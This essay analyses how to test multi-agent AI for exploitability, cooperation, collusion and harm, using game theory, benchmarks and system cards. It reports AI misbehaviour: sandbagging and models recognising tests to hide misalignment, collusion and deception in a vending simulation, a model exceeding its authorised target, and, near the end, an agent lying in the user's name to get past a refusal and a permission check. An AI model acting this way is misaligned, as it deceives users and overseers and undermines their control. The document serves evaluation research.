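When players meet only once, retaliation can't protect a cooperator, and low exploitability may come at a high price. The *Exploitability Welfare Frontier*, which Liu and colleagues introduced in their work on equilibria, measures this price. For each level of exploitability ε, it gives the highest joint payoff that the players can reach if nobody could gain more than ε by deviating alone:

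EWF(ε) = max Σ *u*ᵢ(π), taken over joint strategies π with exploitability at most ε.

A joint strategy may use a shared random signal, such as a coin flip, that assigns each player an action. Exploitability here is the most a player could add to its average payoff by ignoring the signal and always taking the same action.

In Liu and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 0.6 if both cooperate and 0.2 if both defect. A lone defector gets 1 and its partner gets 0. These payoffs determine the whole frontier, which has corners at three points:

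| Exploitability allowed | Highest joint payoff | How the players reach it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | Both defect |
| 0.1 | 1.0 | A coin flip decides which one defects |
| 0.4 | 1.2 | Both cooperate |

If the players allow no exploitability, they end up with the worst joint payoff in the game. Allowing exploitability of 0.1 raises the joint payoff from 0.4 to 1.0. One player then gets everything and the other nothing, but the coin decides which, so the outcome is fair on average. Moving to mutual cooperation adds only another 0.2 to the joint payoff and raises exploitability to 0.4.

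The figure of 0.1 also understates the risk to an honest player. When both players follow the coin flip, each averages 0.5. If one always defects instead, its average rises by 0.1, to 0.6, but the other's falls by 0.4, to 0.1.

Liu and colleagues prove that the trade-off frontier can be flat or arbitrarily steep, depending on the game. In the stag hunt, two hunters do best by pursuing a stag together and neither gains by leaving the other, so the best outcome already has an exploitability of zero and the frontier is flat. Repeating a game can also remove the trade-off, because tit for tat can sustain mutual cooperation. A low exploitability score may therefore reflect wasteful mutual defection in one game and full cooperation in another.

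An agent that refuses every concession may also fail to reach agreement when it bargains. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) studies a game in which two players must choose the same option to get anything. One option pays them 4 and 1, and the other pays them 2 each. The first has the higher total and the second is more equal, so reasonable people could prefer either. If each player insists on a different option, both get nothing.

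Stastny and colleagues made some agents willing to accept either principle, which greatly reduced these failures. But a flexible agent has to settle for whatever a stubborn partner insists on. In this game, the player who could have had 4 gets 2 if its partner accepts only the equal option. A stubborn agent is harder to exploit in this way, but it is more likely to fail to reach a deal with other stubborn agents.

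### Training language models to resist greedy partners

Language models can also learn to protect themselves in a way that wastes the gains from cooperation. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, which also describes the small model that learned to exploit GPT-OSS-120B, used ordinary reinforcement learning to train several open models against copies of themselves, with each player's own payoff as its reward. The models played three games: the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game of dividing items without messages, and the coin-splitting game with messages.

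The models became greedy in every game. When splitting coins, they reported their hands to each other truthfully but still claimed all the coins.

The researchers then tried *Advantage Alignment*, a training method that takes the partner's interests into account. An action's *advantage* is how much better its result is than the agent could have expected in that situation. Ordinary training makes an action more likely if its advantage is positive. Advantage Alignment instead weights the agent's action at time *t* by

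*A*ₜ + βγ*B*ₜ Σ γᵗ⁻ᵏ*A*ₖ, summed over earlier times *k* < *t*.

*A* is the agent's own advantage and *B* is its partner's. The discount factor γ gives recent events more weight, and β sets the strength of the added term. Training favours actions that also help the partner if the agent has recently done well (a positive sum), and actions that hurt the partner if the agent has recently done badly (a negative sum). The agent therefore learns to reward partners that treat it well and punish those that don't.

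The table gives average payoffs per round in the coin-splitting game. The cooperative agents had trained to maximise the joint reward.

| First agent | Second agent | First agent's payoff | Second agent's payoff | Joint payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | Greedy | 27.5 | 27.5 | 55.0 |
| Cooperative | Greedy | 17.5 | 50.6 | 68.1 |
| Advantage Alignment | Greedy | 26.2 | 30.0 | 56.2 |
| Advantage Alignment | Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 41.6 | 83.2 |
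| Advantage Alignment | Cooperative | 44.9 | 37.1 | 82.0 |
| Cooperative | Cooperative | 49.9 | 49.9 | 99.8 |

By worst payoff in the table, the greedy agent ranks first (27.5), Advantage Alignment a close second (26.2) and the cooperative agent last (17.5). But two greedy agents earn only 55 together, while two Advantage Alignment agents earn 83.2. A tester who looked only at worst payoffs would miss this large difference in cooperation.

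A greedy agent also gets less from an Advantage Alignment agent (30.0) than another Advantage Alignment agent does (41.6). A new model trained to earn as much as possible from a frozen Advantage Alignment agent learned to cooperate. This makes the method a practical counterpart to friendly rivalry, although the evidence is experimental and doesn't guarantee a result against every partner.

The payoffs against cooperative agents are less reassuring, since Advantage Alignment seems to take more than its share. This may be partly because two of the eight training runs ended in greedy play. If those two behaved exactly like the greedy agents, the other six would have averaged about 43 against a cooperative partner's 44, which is not exploitation. In the game without messages, however, Advantage Alignment would still be ahead by about 131 to 114 after the same correction. Some of these agents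 probably do exploit partners that never retaliate, much as CAPRI does.

All of these results come from one family of models, Qwen-2.5. With the same settings, all three runs on another model, Olmo 3, broke down and the model's output became malformed.

### How far current models differ

Affonso's study of 25 models shows the same gap between self-protection and cooperation in already released models. The table shows how often three of them cooperated in games of cooperation, both after each type of move by the partner and in the tenth and last round.

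| Model | After the partner cooperated | After the partner defected | In the last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% | 56.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.5% | 2.8% | 0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% | Below 2.7% |

All three models rarely cooperate with a partner that has just defected, so a constant defector would get little from any of them. But Claude Opus 4.6 nearly always returns a partner's cooperation and GPT-5 Nano almost never does, a difference that a tester would miss by checking only how they respond to defection.

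In the last round, Claude often cooperates even though its partner can no longer punish it for defecting, which leaves it open to a final defection. Gemini 3 Pro cooperates in more than half of cases up to round 9 and then always defects. This makes it harder to exploit at the end than Claude, but only because it takes advantage of its partner first.

These comparisons are approximate. Affonso tested Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro only against fixed strategies, with one trial for each combination of game and strategy, while GPT-5 Nano also played other language models. The gap between 92.8% and 2.1% is far too large for these limitations to explain, but they may account for the whole gap between 4.5% and 2.8%.

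Cooperation also depends on the rules. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models in four social dilemmas, including the prisoner's dilemma and a game in which three players contribute to a public good. It ran each dilemma once on its own, then added mechanisms that can make cooperation worthwhile. In one, the players meet repeatedly. In another, they can let a mediator act for them, which chooses based on who else has delegated. In a third, they can sign binding contracts to pay one another for certain actions.

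The scores below are average payoffs, rescaled so that 0 is the payoff if everybody defects and 1 the payoff if everybody cooperates. For the last column, Tewolde and colleagues simulated a population in which the models that earned more became more common.

| Mechanism | All six models equally common | After selection for higher payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
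| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Without a mechanism to encourage cooperation, the newer models almost always defected. This protected them from exploitation but meant they missed nearly all the gains from cooperation. With the right mechanism, the same models cooperated much more, so their defection in single games is poor evidence of how they will treat partners elsewhere. Reputation worked less well. When models met new partners each round and saw those partners' past moves, they scored 0.32, and seeing more of the history lowered the score to 0.23.

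Tewolde and colleagues told every model to maximise its own points, so the results show how models pursue a selfish goal, which may differ from how they behave by default. It is still worrying that a version of Gemini 3 Flash scored 1.14 with contracts. No outcome in these dilemmas gives the players more in total than full cooperation, and contracts only move payoffs between them, so the extra 0.14 must have come from other players. A tester who saw only Gemini's own score would count this result as a success.

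### The case for making agents hard to exploit

Exploitability still matters. The Cooperative AI Foundation asks researchers to distinguish cooperativeness from pure altruism, because companies are unlikely to deploy an unconditional cooperator in most real settings. If so, an agent that is cooperative but easy to exploit makes nobody safer, because its owner will replace it with one that is harder to exploit.

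CoopEval offers some support for this. GPT-4o, the oldest model tested, cooperated about half the time in most of the single games. It scored −0.13 on average, less than it would have earned if everybody had defected, and it died out when Tewolde and colleagues selected for higher payoffs.

An exploitable agent can also make the world worse for others by rewarding those who exploit it. Suppose a share *x* of a large population always cooperates and the rest play tit for tat, in matches long enough for the first round not to matter. Everyone in this population averages 3. A newcomer that always defects gets 5 from the unconditional cooperators and 1 from the others, for an average of

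5*x* + (1 − *x*) = 1 + 4*x*.

Defection earns more than cooperation once *x* is above one half. Until defectors arrive, the two kinds of cooperator earn the same payoff, so nothing keeps *x* low. In Hilbe and colleagues' simulations, altruists spread among more guarded cooperators in this way, which allowed selfish strategies to invade.

The same calculation shows how retaliation can protect others. If *x* is below one half, a partner that can't tell the two kinds apart earns more by always cooperating than by always defecting. The unconditional cooperators then get 3 a round because other agents are ready to punish. Tewolde and colleagues call such players second-order free riders, because they leave the burden of punishing to others. Their protection is fragile, since a partner can defect once to find out who doesn't retaliate.

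This is a strong case against building agents that cooperate unconditionally. But it supports agents that respond to how their partners behave, a narrower group than agents that are hard to exploit. An agent that always defects can't deter anyone, because it defects whatever its partner does. *Conditional cooperation with longer memory* (Glynatsi, Akin and colleagues, 2024) describes a more suitable standard, which requires that the agent never defect first and that its partner be unable to do better than by cooperating fully. An agent that always defects fails both conditions. An extortioner meets the second but fails the first.

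Deterrence also protects only those whom defection would hurt, so it does not protect the customers of two colluding sellers. Tewolde and colleagues warn that their mechanisms could therefore support collusion.

Low exploitability may therefore be necessary for cooperation to last, but it isn't evidence that an agent cooperates. Whether it is necessary depends on the setting. Where exploiters are common and nobody else restrains them, an agent that can't protect itself will probably lose its partners' cooperation or its owner's support. Binding contracts or a trustworthy mediator can provide some of that protection instead, but not all of it. Even with contracts available, GPT-4o scored only 0.45, the lowest of the six models.

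## Which worst case supports which safety claim

Resistance to exploitation supports a claim about the agent's own payoff and very little else. A developer who wants to claim more needs to write out the full claim, then use it to choose other partners and other measurements for the test.

### The parts of a safety claim

Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, describe a *safety case* as a structured argument that an AI system is unlikely to cause unacceptable harm. For an agent that deals with other agents, the central claim in such an argument has this form:

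for every partner *s* in the set *S*, *H*(*a*, *s*) ≤ ℓ.

Here *a* is the evaluated agent, *H* is a stated harm to stated people, and ℓ is the highest level of that harm the developer will accept. For the retailer's purchasing agent, the claim might be that no negotiator on a particular trading platform can make the retailer pay more than $500 above what a competent buyer would have paid.

Each part has to match the test. If the tester tries only negotiators that want a profit, one that overcharges the retailer by $900 refutes the claim, but if none overcharges it by more than $500, the claim is still unproven because the platform may also admit saboteurs. A hacker who alters the retailer's records might cause a larger loss, but that doesn't refute the claim if *S* excludes hackers. A developer can therefore make a claim easier to support by narrowing *S*, provided it also keeps the excluded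 partners away from the agent.

The $500 limit protects only the retailer's money, so the test can't support a claim about the retailer's customers. The developer should set the limit before the test, since a limit picked afterwards can make any agent pass. The claim should also specify the agent's instructions and memory, since Cahyono's agents behaved differently once they had a history of colluding.

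### Five claims and their tests

| Claim about the agent | Target that bears on it | Result that would refute it | Target that looks relevant but isn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| It protects its user's interests | The user's payoff against minimisers and exploiters | The user ends up below the stated minimum | Joint welfare |
| It does not wreck gains that were available | Welfare regret | A better agent would have produced far more with the same partner | Lowest joint welfare |
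| It does not start or escalate conflict | Response to a provoking partner and to a peaceful control | Hostility without provocation, or hostility that outgrows or outlasts it | Payoff against a constant attacker |
| It does not join schemes against outsiders | Bystanders' losses with a bystander-harming partner | Outsiders lose more than they would have with a reference agent | Joint welfare |
| It cooperates with willing partners | Result with the willing partner it treats worst | A willing partner misses most of the gains from cooperation | Any result with hostile partners alone |

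Joint welfare is a misleading measure of the user's interests because it also counts what the attacker gains. The share of negotiations that end in a deal is no better. *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 language model agents on price negotiations. The leading models closed nearly every deal that could benefit both sides, but they differed in how much of the gain they kept. In some negotiations, no price could benefit both sides, so closing a deal was a failure.

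The lowest joint payoff is a poor test of the claim about available gains because saboteurs can drive it down. Even welfare regret penalises an agent for defending itself, so a developer who considers self-defence acceptable should limit *S* to partners that would have shared the gains.

A constant attacker can't test the claim about conflict, since tit for tat and grim trigger respond to it identically. Joint welfare is a misleading measure for schemes against outsiders, because it rises when sellers collude.

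### Willing partners

Testing an agent only against hostile partners cannot show that it cooperates with willing ones. Against a partner that always defects, tit for tat acts just like an agent that never cooperates, except in the first round. To find the worst case for the claim that an agent cooperates with willing partners, the tester can search among willing partners only. The hardest may be a hesitant one that defects first and then copies the agent's previous move.

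The term "willing" needs a definition. *Social Cooperation in Conversational AI Agents* (Çelikok, Bandyopadhyay and Loftin, 2025) models a cooperative population with two conditions. Its members are *consistent*, meaning that no single fixed action would have earned them much more against the moves their partner made. They are also *compatible*, meaning that any two of them do about as well as they would in some efficient Nash equilibrium of the one-round game, where "efficient" means that no other equilibrium is better for both players. An AI agent that joins this population aims for low *altruistic regret*, which is how far its partner's payoff falls below what the partner would get in the efficient equilibrium it likes least.

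Scoring the partner's loss is useful because the agent's own payoff doesn't include it. But in the prisoner's dilemma, the definition gives the wrong partners. Two constant defectors meet both conditions, because mutual defection is the only equilibrium of a single round. Two tit-for-tat players who cooperate throughout are not consistent, because each could have earned 2 more per round by defecting against the moves the other made. An agent that always defects against tit for tat has an altruistic regret of only 1 over ten rounds, although mutual cooperation would have given its partner 21 more points. The definition suits tasks that mainly require coordination, such as dividing up office work. In a social dilemma, the tester should instead measure the partner's shortfall from mutual cooperation.

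A safety claim can also depend on why the agent cooperates. *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (2026) distinguishes an agent that values its partner's payoff for its own sake from one that cooperates because it expects something in return. To tell them apart, a researcher can add or remove the conditions that make cooperation advantageous, such as repeated meetings, reputations and channels for communication. An agent that stops cooperating when these disappear was probably acting out of self-interest. Self-interested cooperation may be enough if every partner in *S* is a long-term supplier, but not if *S* includes strangers whom the agent will meet once.

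A good result on a shared task can also hide a lack of cooperation. *Who is Helping Whom?* (Biswas, Palod and colleagues, 2025) points out that studies of human-AI teams usually score only the task, not whether the partners helped each other. In a kitchen where each cook can make soup alone, a pair may score well without either helping the other.

### Choosing a reference agent

When a test ends badly, the partner may be mostly to blame. Testers can isolate the evaluated agent's share of any harm, not just harm to bystanders, by comparing the agent with a reference agent, but the result depends on which reference they choose.

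*Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) defines harm as how much better off a person would have been if the agent had taken a default action. It suggests a placebo as the default for a drug, and standard clinical practice for a negligent medical decision. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) asks anyone who alleges harm to justify both the default and the measure of how well off the person is.

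Keppo and colleagues' simulated market shows how much this choice matters. Suppose a rival always charges $1.80 and the evaluated agent charges $1.70. The market's demand formula then gives customers a surplus of $47 per 100 potential buyers. The table compares this with the surplus they would have had with a reference agent in the evaluated agent's place.

| Reference agent | Its price | Customers' surplus | Evaluated agent's effect on customers |
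|---|---|---|---|
| Inactive: stays out of the market | None | $29 | $18 gain |
| Typical, if most agents match the rival | $1.80 | $42 | $5 gain |
| Self-interested: maximises its profit this round | $1.61 | $52 | $5 loss |
| Competitive: charges the two-seller competitive price | $1.47 | $61 | $14 loss |
| Best for customers without making a loss | $1.00 | $101 | $54 loss |

The same price of $1.70 therefore helps customers by two standards and harms them by three.

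An inactive reference works for testing whether a deal was better than no deal. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026), for example, sets each player's baseline at the highest score that player could reach in a version of the game without interaction, and one of its measures is whether both players beat their baselines. An inactive reference is far too lenient as a test for collusion, because customers nearly always prefer a second seller to a monopoly. With a typical reference, collusion passes as normal once most agents collude. If the reference is an agent that sells at cost, almost every business would fail the test.

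The self-interested reference is the most useful of the five for detecting a scheme. *Measuring Cooperation with Counterfactual Planning* (Barnett, Wantlin and Adams, 2026) defines cooperation by comparison with the outcome a self-interested agent would have brought about, given how the others behave. By charging $1.70 instead of $1.61, the evaluated agent gives up about $1 of its own profit per 100 potential buyers, adds about $5 to its rival's profit and costs customers about $5. This is cooperation if only the sellers' payoffs count, but it is also what a tester looking for a cartel should worry about.

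Barnett and colleagues' definition also requires a time horizon. The rival in this example never changes its price, so the horizon makes no difference. But against a rival that punishes price cuts, a patient self-interested agent would keep its price high, and using that agent as the reference would excuse the collusion. A tester should therefore base the reference on profit in the current round.

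The best possible agent is still the right reference for the claim about wrecked gains, because that claim concerns what somebody could have achieved.

An average can hide harm even when the reference is right. Richens and colleagues describe a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% and does nothing for the rest. Another cures 80% and kills the other 20%. Four in five patients survive with either, but the first treatment kills nobody, while half of those killed by the second, or 10% of all patients, would have lived without it. Similarly, an agent's contracts might leave a town's residents no worse off on average while making some of them much worse off. To find such losses, the tester should compare each person's outcome with what the reference would have produced for that person, and add up the losses before subtracting anybody's gains. Outcome statistics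 alone don't provide this comparison, but a simulation can, because the tester can replay the same situation with the same random events and change only the agent.

Fixed partners can also show why an agent fell short. Zhang and colleagues programmed the other negotiator, so they could calculate the best policy against it. They then gave the evaluated agent first the correct probabilities for its partner's hidden limits and attitude, then the true values. If the correct probabilities improve its results, the agent had misjudged its partner, and if it still falls short of the best policy when it knows the true values, it negotiates badly. Their best policy maximises the agent's own gain, so the comparison supports only the claim about the user's interests.

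Responsibility depends on more than differences in outcome. Wu, Sridhar and Gerstenberg argue in *Helping and hindering as counterfactual difference-making* that people judge whether someone helped or hindered another person by considering both the difference the action made and the intention behind it. By that standard, an agent that tries to keep prices up and fails still deserves some blame, however little its customers lose.

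### What a search can prove

The claim covers every partner in *S*, but a tester can usually try only some of them, so the most harm found is only a lower bound on the worst case. One partner that pushes the harm above ℓ refutes the claim, however the tester found it. A search that finds no such partner doesn't prove the claim, because it may have missed one. For example, one of Lauffer and colleagues' attackers missed a weakness that another exposed.

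A failed search for a weakness can still be evidence for a safety claim. The evidence is stronger if the same search finds a known weakness that the tester planted in a copy of the agent, or if several different search methods also fail. In a game as small as the ten-round prisoner's dilemma, the tester can solve for the worst partner exactly, which gives a proof.

Random sampling supports a weaker claim about frequency. If the tester draws *n* partners at random from those the agent will meet and none causes unacceptable harm, the tester can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3/*n* of all such partners would cause it. After 1,000 trials without such harm, the limit is 0.3%, which still allows up to 30 failures in 10,000 deployments.

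Rare behaviour is therefore hard to find by sampling. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, reports that internal monitoring caught the model circumventing restrictions in fewer than 1 in 10,000 completions. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, a random sample of 4,100 completions would have only about a one-in-three chance of including at least one case. Anthropic considers some behaviours so rare that no feasible number of test sessions could characterise them. Choosing partners to provoke a rare behaviour can make it common enough to see, but the resulting rate doesn't measure how common it is in normal use.

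After a known failure is fixed, testers also need to search again for new ones. OpenAI built a test of whether a model goes beyond its authorised target when given a difficult or impossible task. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. This is strong evidence of improvement on this kind of task, but much weaker evidence about situations outside the test, where the improvement may not hold. Retraining KataGo, for example, stopped the old adversary but not a new one.

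### Agents that can't do harm yet

A tester may also find no harm because the agent is not capable enough to cause it. The Cooperative AI Foundation expects several dangerous behaviours to appear only when agents pursue goals more consistently and become harder to exploit. A safety claim that rests on an agent's incompetence therefore does not extend to a more capable model.

To find out whether a safety claim rests on incompetence, the tester can openly ask the agent to do the harmful thing in a simulation, such as forming the most profitable cartel it can. If the agent fails, its good record with partners who tried to collude shows only that it lacked the skill. If it succeeds but declines the same cartel when a partner proposes it, the record is much better evidence of its disposition. An agent might also fail on purpose, which researchers call *sandbagging*.

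### Models that recognise a test

Sandbagging is one way an agent may behave differently when it knows someone is testing it. Kovařík and colleagues compare this broader problem to Volkswagen's diesel cars, whose software detected emissions tests and temporarily cut pollution.

They work through an example. A company runs 1,000 tests on a coding assistant and then uses it 10,000 times, but only if no test catches it writing deliberately insecure code. Before testing, the company thinks the assistant is as likely as not to be misaligned. What a perfect test record is worth depends on how a misaligned assistant would behave:

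- **It misbehaves in 1% of tasks, whatever the circumstances.** It would then pass all 1,000 tests about once in 23,000 attempts, so a perfect record makes the company almost certain that the assistant is safe.
- **It can always tell a test from real use.** It behaves well in every test, so a perfect record leaves the odds exactly where they were.
- **It can never tell them apart, and gains nothing from deployment unless it misbehaves.** Its best plan is to misbehave in about 1 task in 1,000. It then has a 37% chance of passing, after which it would plant about ten security flaws. A perfect record lowers the probability of misalignment from 50% to about 27%.

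An assistant that can sometimes tell real use from a test is harder to analyse. If real use is likely to contain an unmistakable clue, the assistant can behave well until it sees one. Adding more tests then doesn't help, because it never misbehaves in any of them. Kovařík and colleagues describe these models as deliberately simple and warn against treating their numbers as predictions.

Adversarial partners may be particularly likely to make an agent suspect that it is being tested, because a search for the worst partner tends to produce extreme behaviour. One simulated blocker, for example, won by collapsing on the ground. The more extreme the partner, the less the result may reveal about ordinary use. A tester can reduce this risk by giving hostile and willing partners the same opening moves, or by starting from records of real negotiations and changing only what the partner does next.

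Kovařík and colleagues also consider an assistant that can do harm in a way the company doesn't recognise as harm. A misaligned assistant would then never simply comply, because unrecognised harm serves it better and carries no risk. A tester who recorded only the sellers' profits would likewise fail to recognise tacit collusion as harm.

Nobody knows how often models recognise tests of this kind. *GT-HarmBench* used a language model to check the written reasoning of ten models for signs that they recognised the benchmark as a test and changed their behaviour to pass it. The average score was 0.34%, and no model exceeded 2%. But a model may recognise a test without writing it down, so 0.34% is best read as a minimum. Anthropic examined the internal workings of Claude Mythos 5.1 and found awareness of being evaluated that the model had not put into words.

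### One score or several

A developer with results on several targets could combine them into one score. In the ten-round game, the tester might add an agent's lowest own payoff to the joint payoff after a provocation, then subtract the customer's largest loss. The table shows this score with equal weights and with triple weight on the customer's loss.

| Agent | Lowest own payoff | Joint payoff after a provocation | Customer's largest loss | Score, equal weights | Score, customer's loss tripled |
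|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 10 | 20 | 20 | 10 | −30 |
| Tit for tat | 9 | 50 | 40 | 19 | −61 |
| Grim trigger | 9 | 26 | 40 | −5 | −85 |
| Tit for two tats | 8 | 59 | 40 | 27 | −53 |
| Always cooperate | 0 | 59 | 40 | 19 | −61 |

With equal weights, tit for two tats wins, and tit for tat ties with the agent that always cooperates, even though tit for tat protects its user and the other agent gives everything away. When the customer gets more weight, the agent that always defects wins. The game doesn't determine the right weights, and a retailer, its suppliers and its customers would probably choose different ones.

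The separate results still settle some comparisons. Tit for tat is at least as good as grim trigger on all three measures and better on one, so no set of positive weights could put grim trigger ahead. Likewise, tit for two tats is at least as good as the agent that always cooperates on every measure and better on at least one. Only the choice among the other three agents requires a judgement about whose losses matter more.

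Impartiality can settle a few more disagreements over which agreement to choose. Stastny and colleagues give an example with two possible agreements, one paying the players 15 and 10 and the other 1 and 11. The second player prefers the second agreement. But any rule that treats the players alike and favours higher payoffs selects the first, because its larger payoff is higher (15 against 11) and so is its smaller one (10 against 1).

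Another advantage of separate limits is that every agent can fail them. Suppose the developer requires an own payoff of at least 8, a joint payoff of at least 50 and a customer's loss of at most 30. None of the five agents meets all three limits, so the developer should deploy none of them in this market, even though one would rank first on a combined score.

A combined score should not replace the separate results, because each claim concerns a different harm to different people. But a developer must eventually decide whether to release a product, and can easily emphasise the flattering results in a long list. Limits also depend on value judgements, and a developer can set them leniently. For these reasons, developers should publish the limits in advance, and perhaps also publish a combined score, with its weights, beside the separate results.

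Money earned is a particularly risky summary of an agent's performance. *Anthropic Releases Claude Opus 4.6 System Card* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 made $8,017 in the vending simulation Vending-Bench 2, beating the previous best of $5,478. The system card also described price collusion, deception and false claims. A reader who saw only the earnings would have counted any gains from collusion as progress.

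### What developers test

System cards are the reports in which developers describe how they tested a model. In 2026, they covered hostile people and hostile text more fully than hostile or colluding agents.

Anthropic's September 2026 card describes an automated audit of about 4,100 sessions per model. In each session, an investigator model probes the evaluated model in a simulated situation, and a judge model then scores the behaviour on several dozen scales. One scale, misaligned behaviour, covers many kinds of concern. Mythos 5.1 scored slightly worse on that scale than the earlier Claude Opus 5, but the separate scores showed that it ignored explicit constraints less often. All of the scores are averages over a mix of scenarios rather than estimates of a worst case, and Anthropic considers them useful mainly for comparing models.

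Some of the scales do involve a partner that recruits the model into harming others. One measures whether the model willingly helps people commit fraud. Another uses a prompt, apparently from a second AI, that asks for help undermining a safety measure or copying the model's weights to an unauthorised server. Both are relevant to the claim about schemes against outsiders. Anthropic also tests *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. This test concerns the user's interests. In July, Anthropic also reported tests of prompt injection, malicious use and influence operations for Claude Opus 5.

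OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra with requests from people trying to break its safeguards. It also asked the model, as an agent, to do harmful things such as plan a violent attack or commit fraud, and checked for unnecessary refusals.

The September card acknowledges "relatively thin coverage of multi-agent scenarios". The investigator model plays any other agents, and Anthropic notes that this may not reproduce how real groups of agents behave. The table of contents has no heading for negotiation, threats or price collusion. The card's scales for misuse, uncooperative behaviour, misleading users and the model's own initiative don't name them either, though the catch-all scale could cover them. The contents list a multi-agent section, but under capabilities. Vending-Bench does not appear in the September contents, though Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 included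 it in June.

An incident in the September card suggests that these gaps matter. Fable 5.1 had asked a second agent to post a code review, and the second agent refused because a message from another agent is not a user's consent. Fable 5.1 then started a new agent and told it, in the user's name, that the user had written the review and wanted it posted. The user had only typed "post" and had not written the review. An automatic permission check blocked the command. In this incident the evaluated model was the deceptive partner, and the second agent refused correctly outside any designed test.
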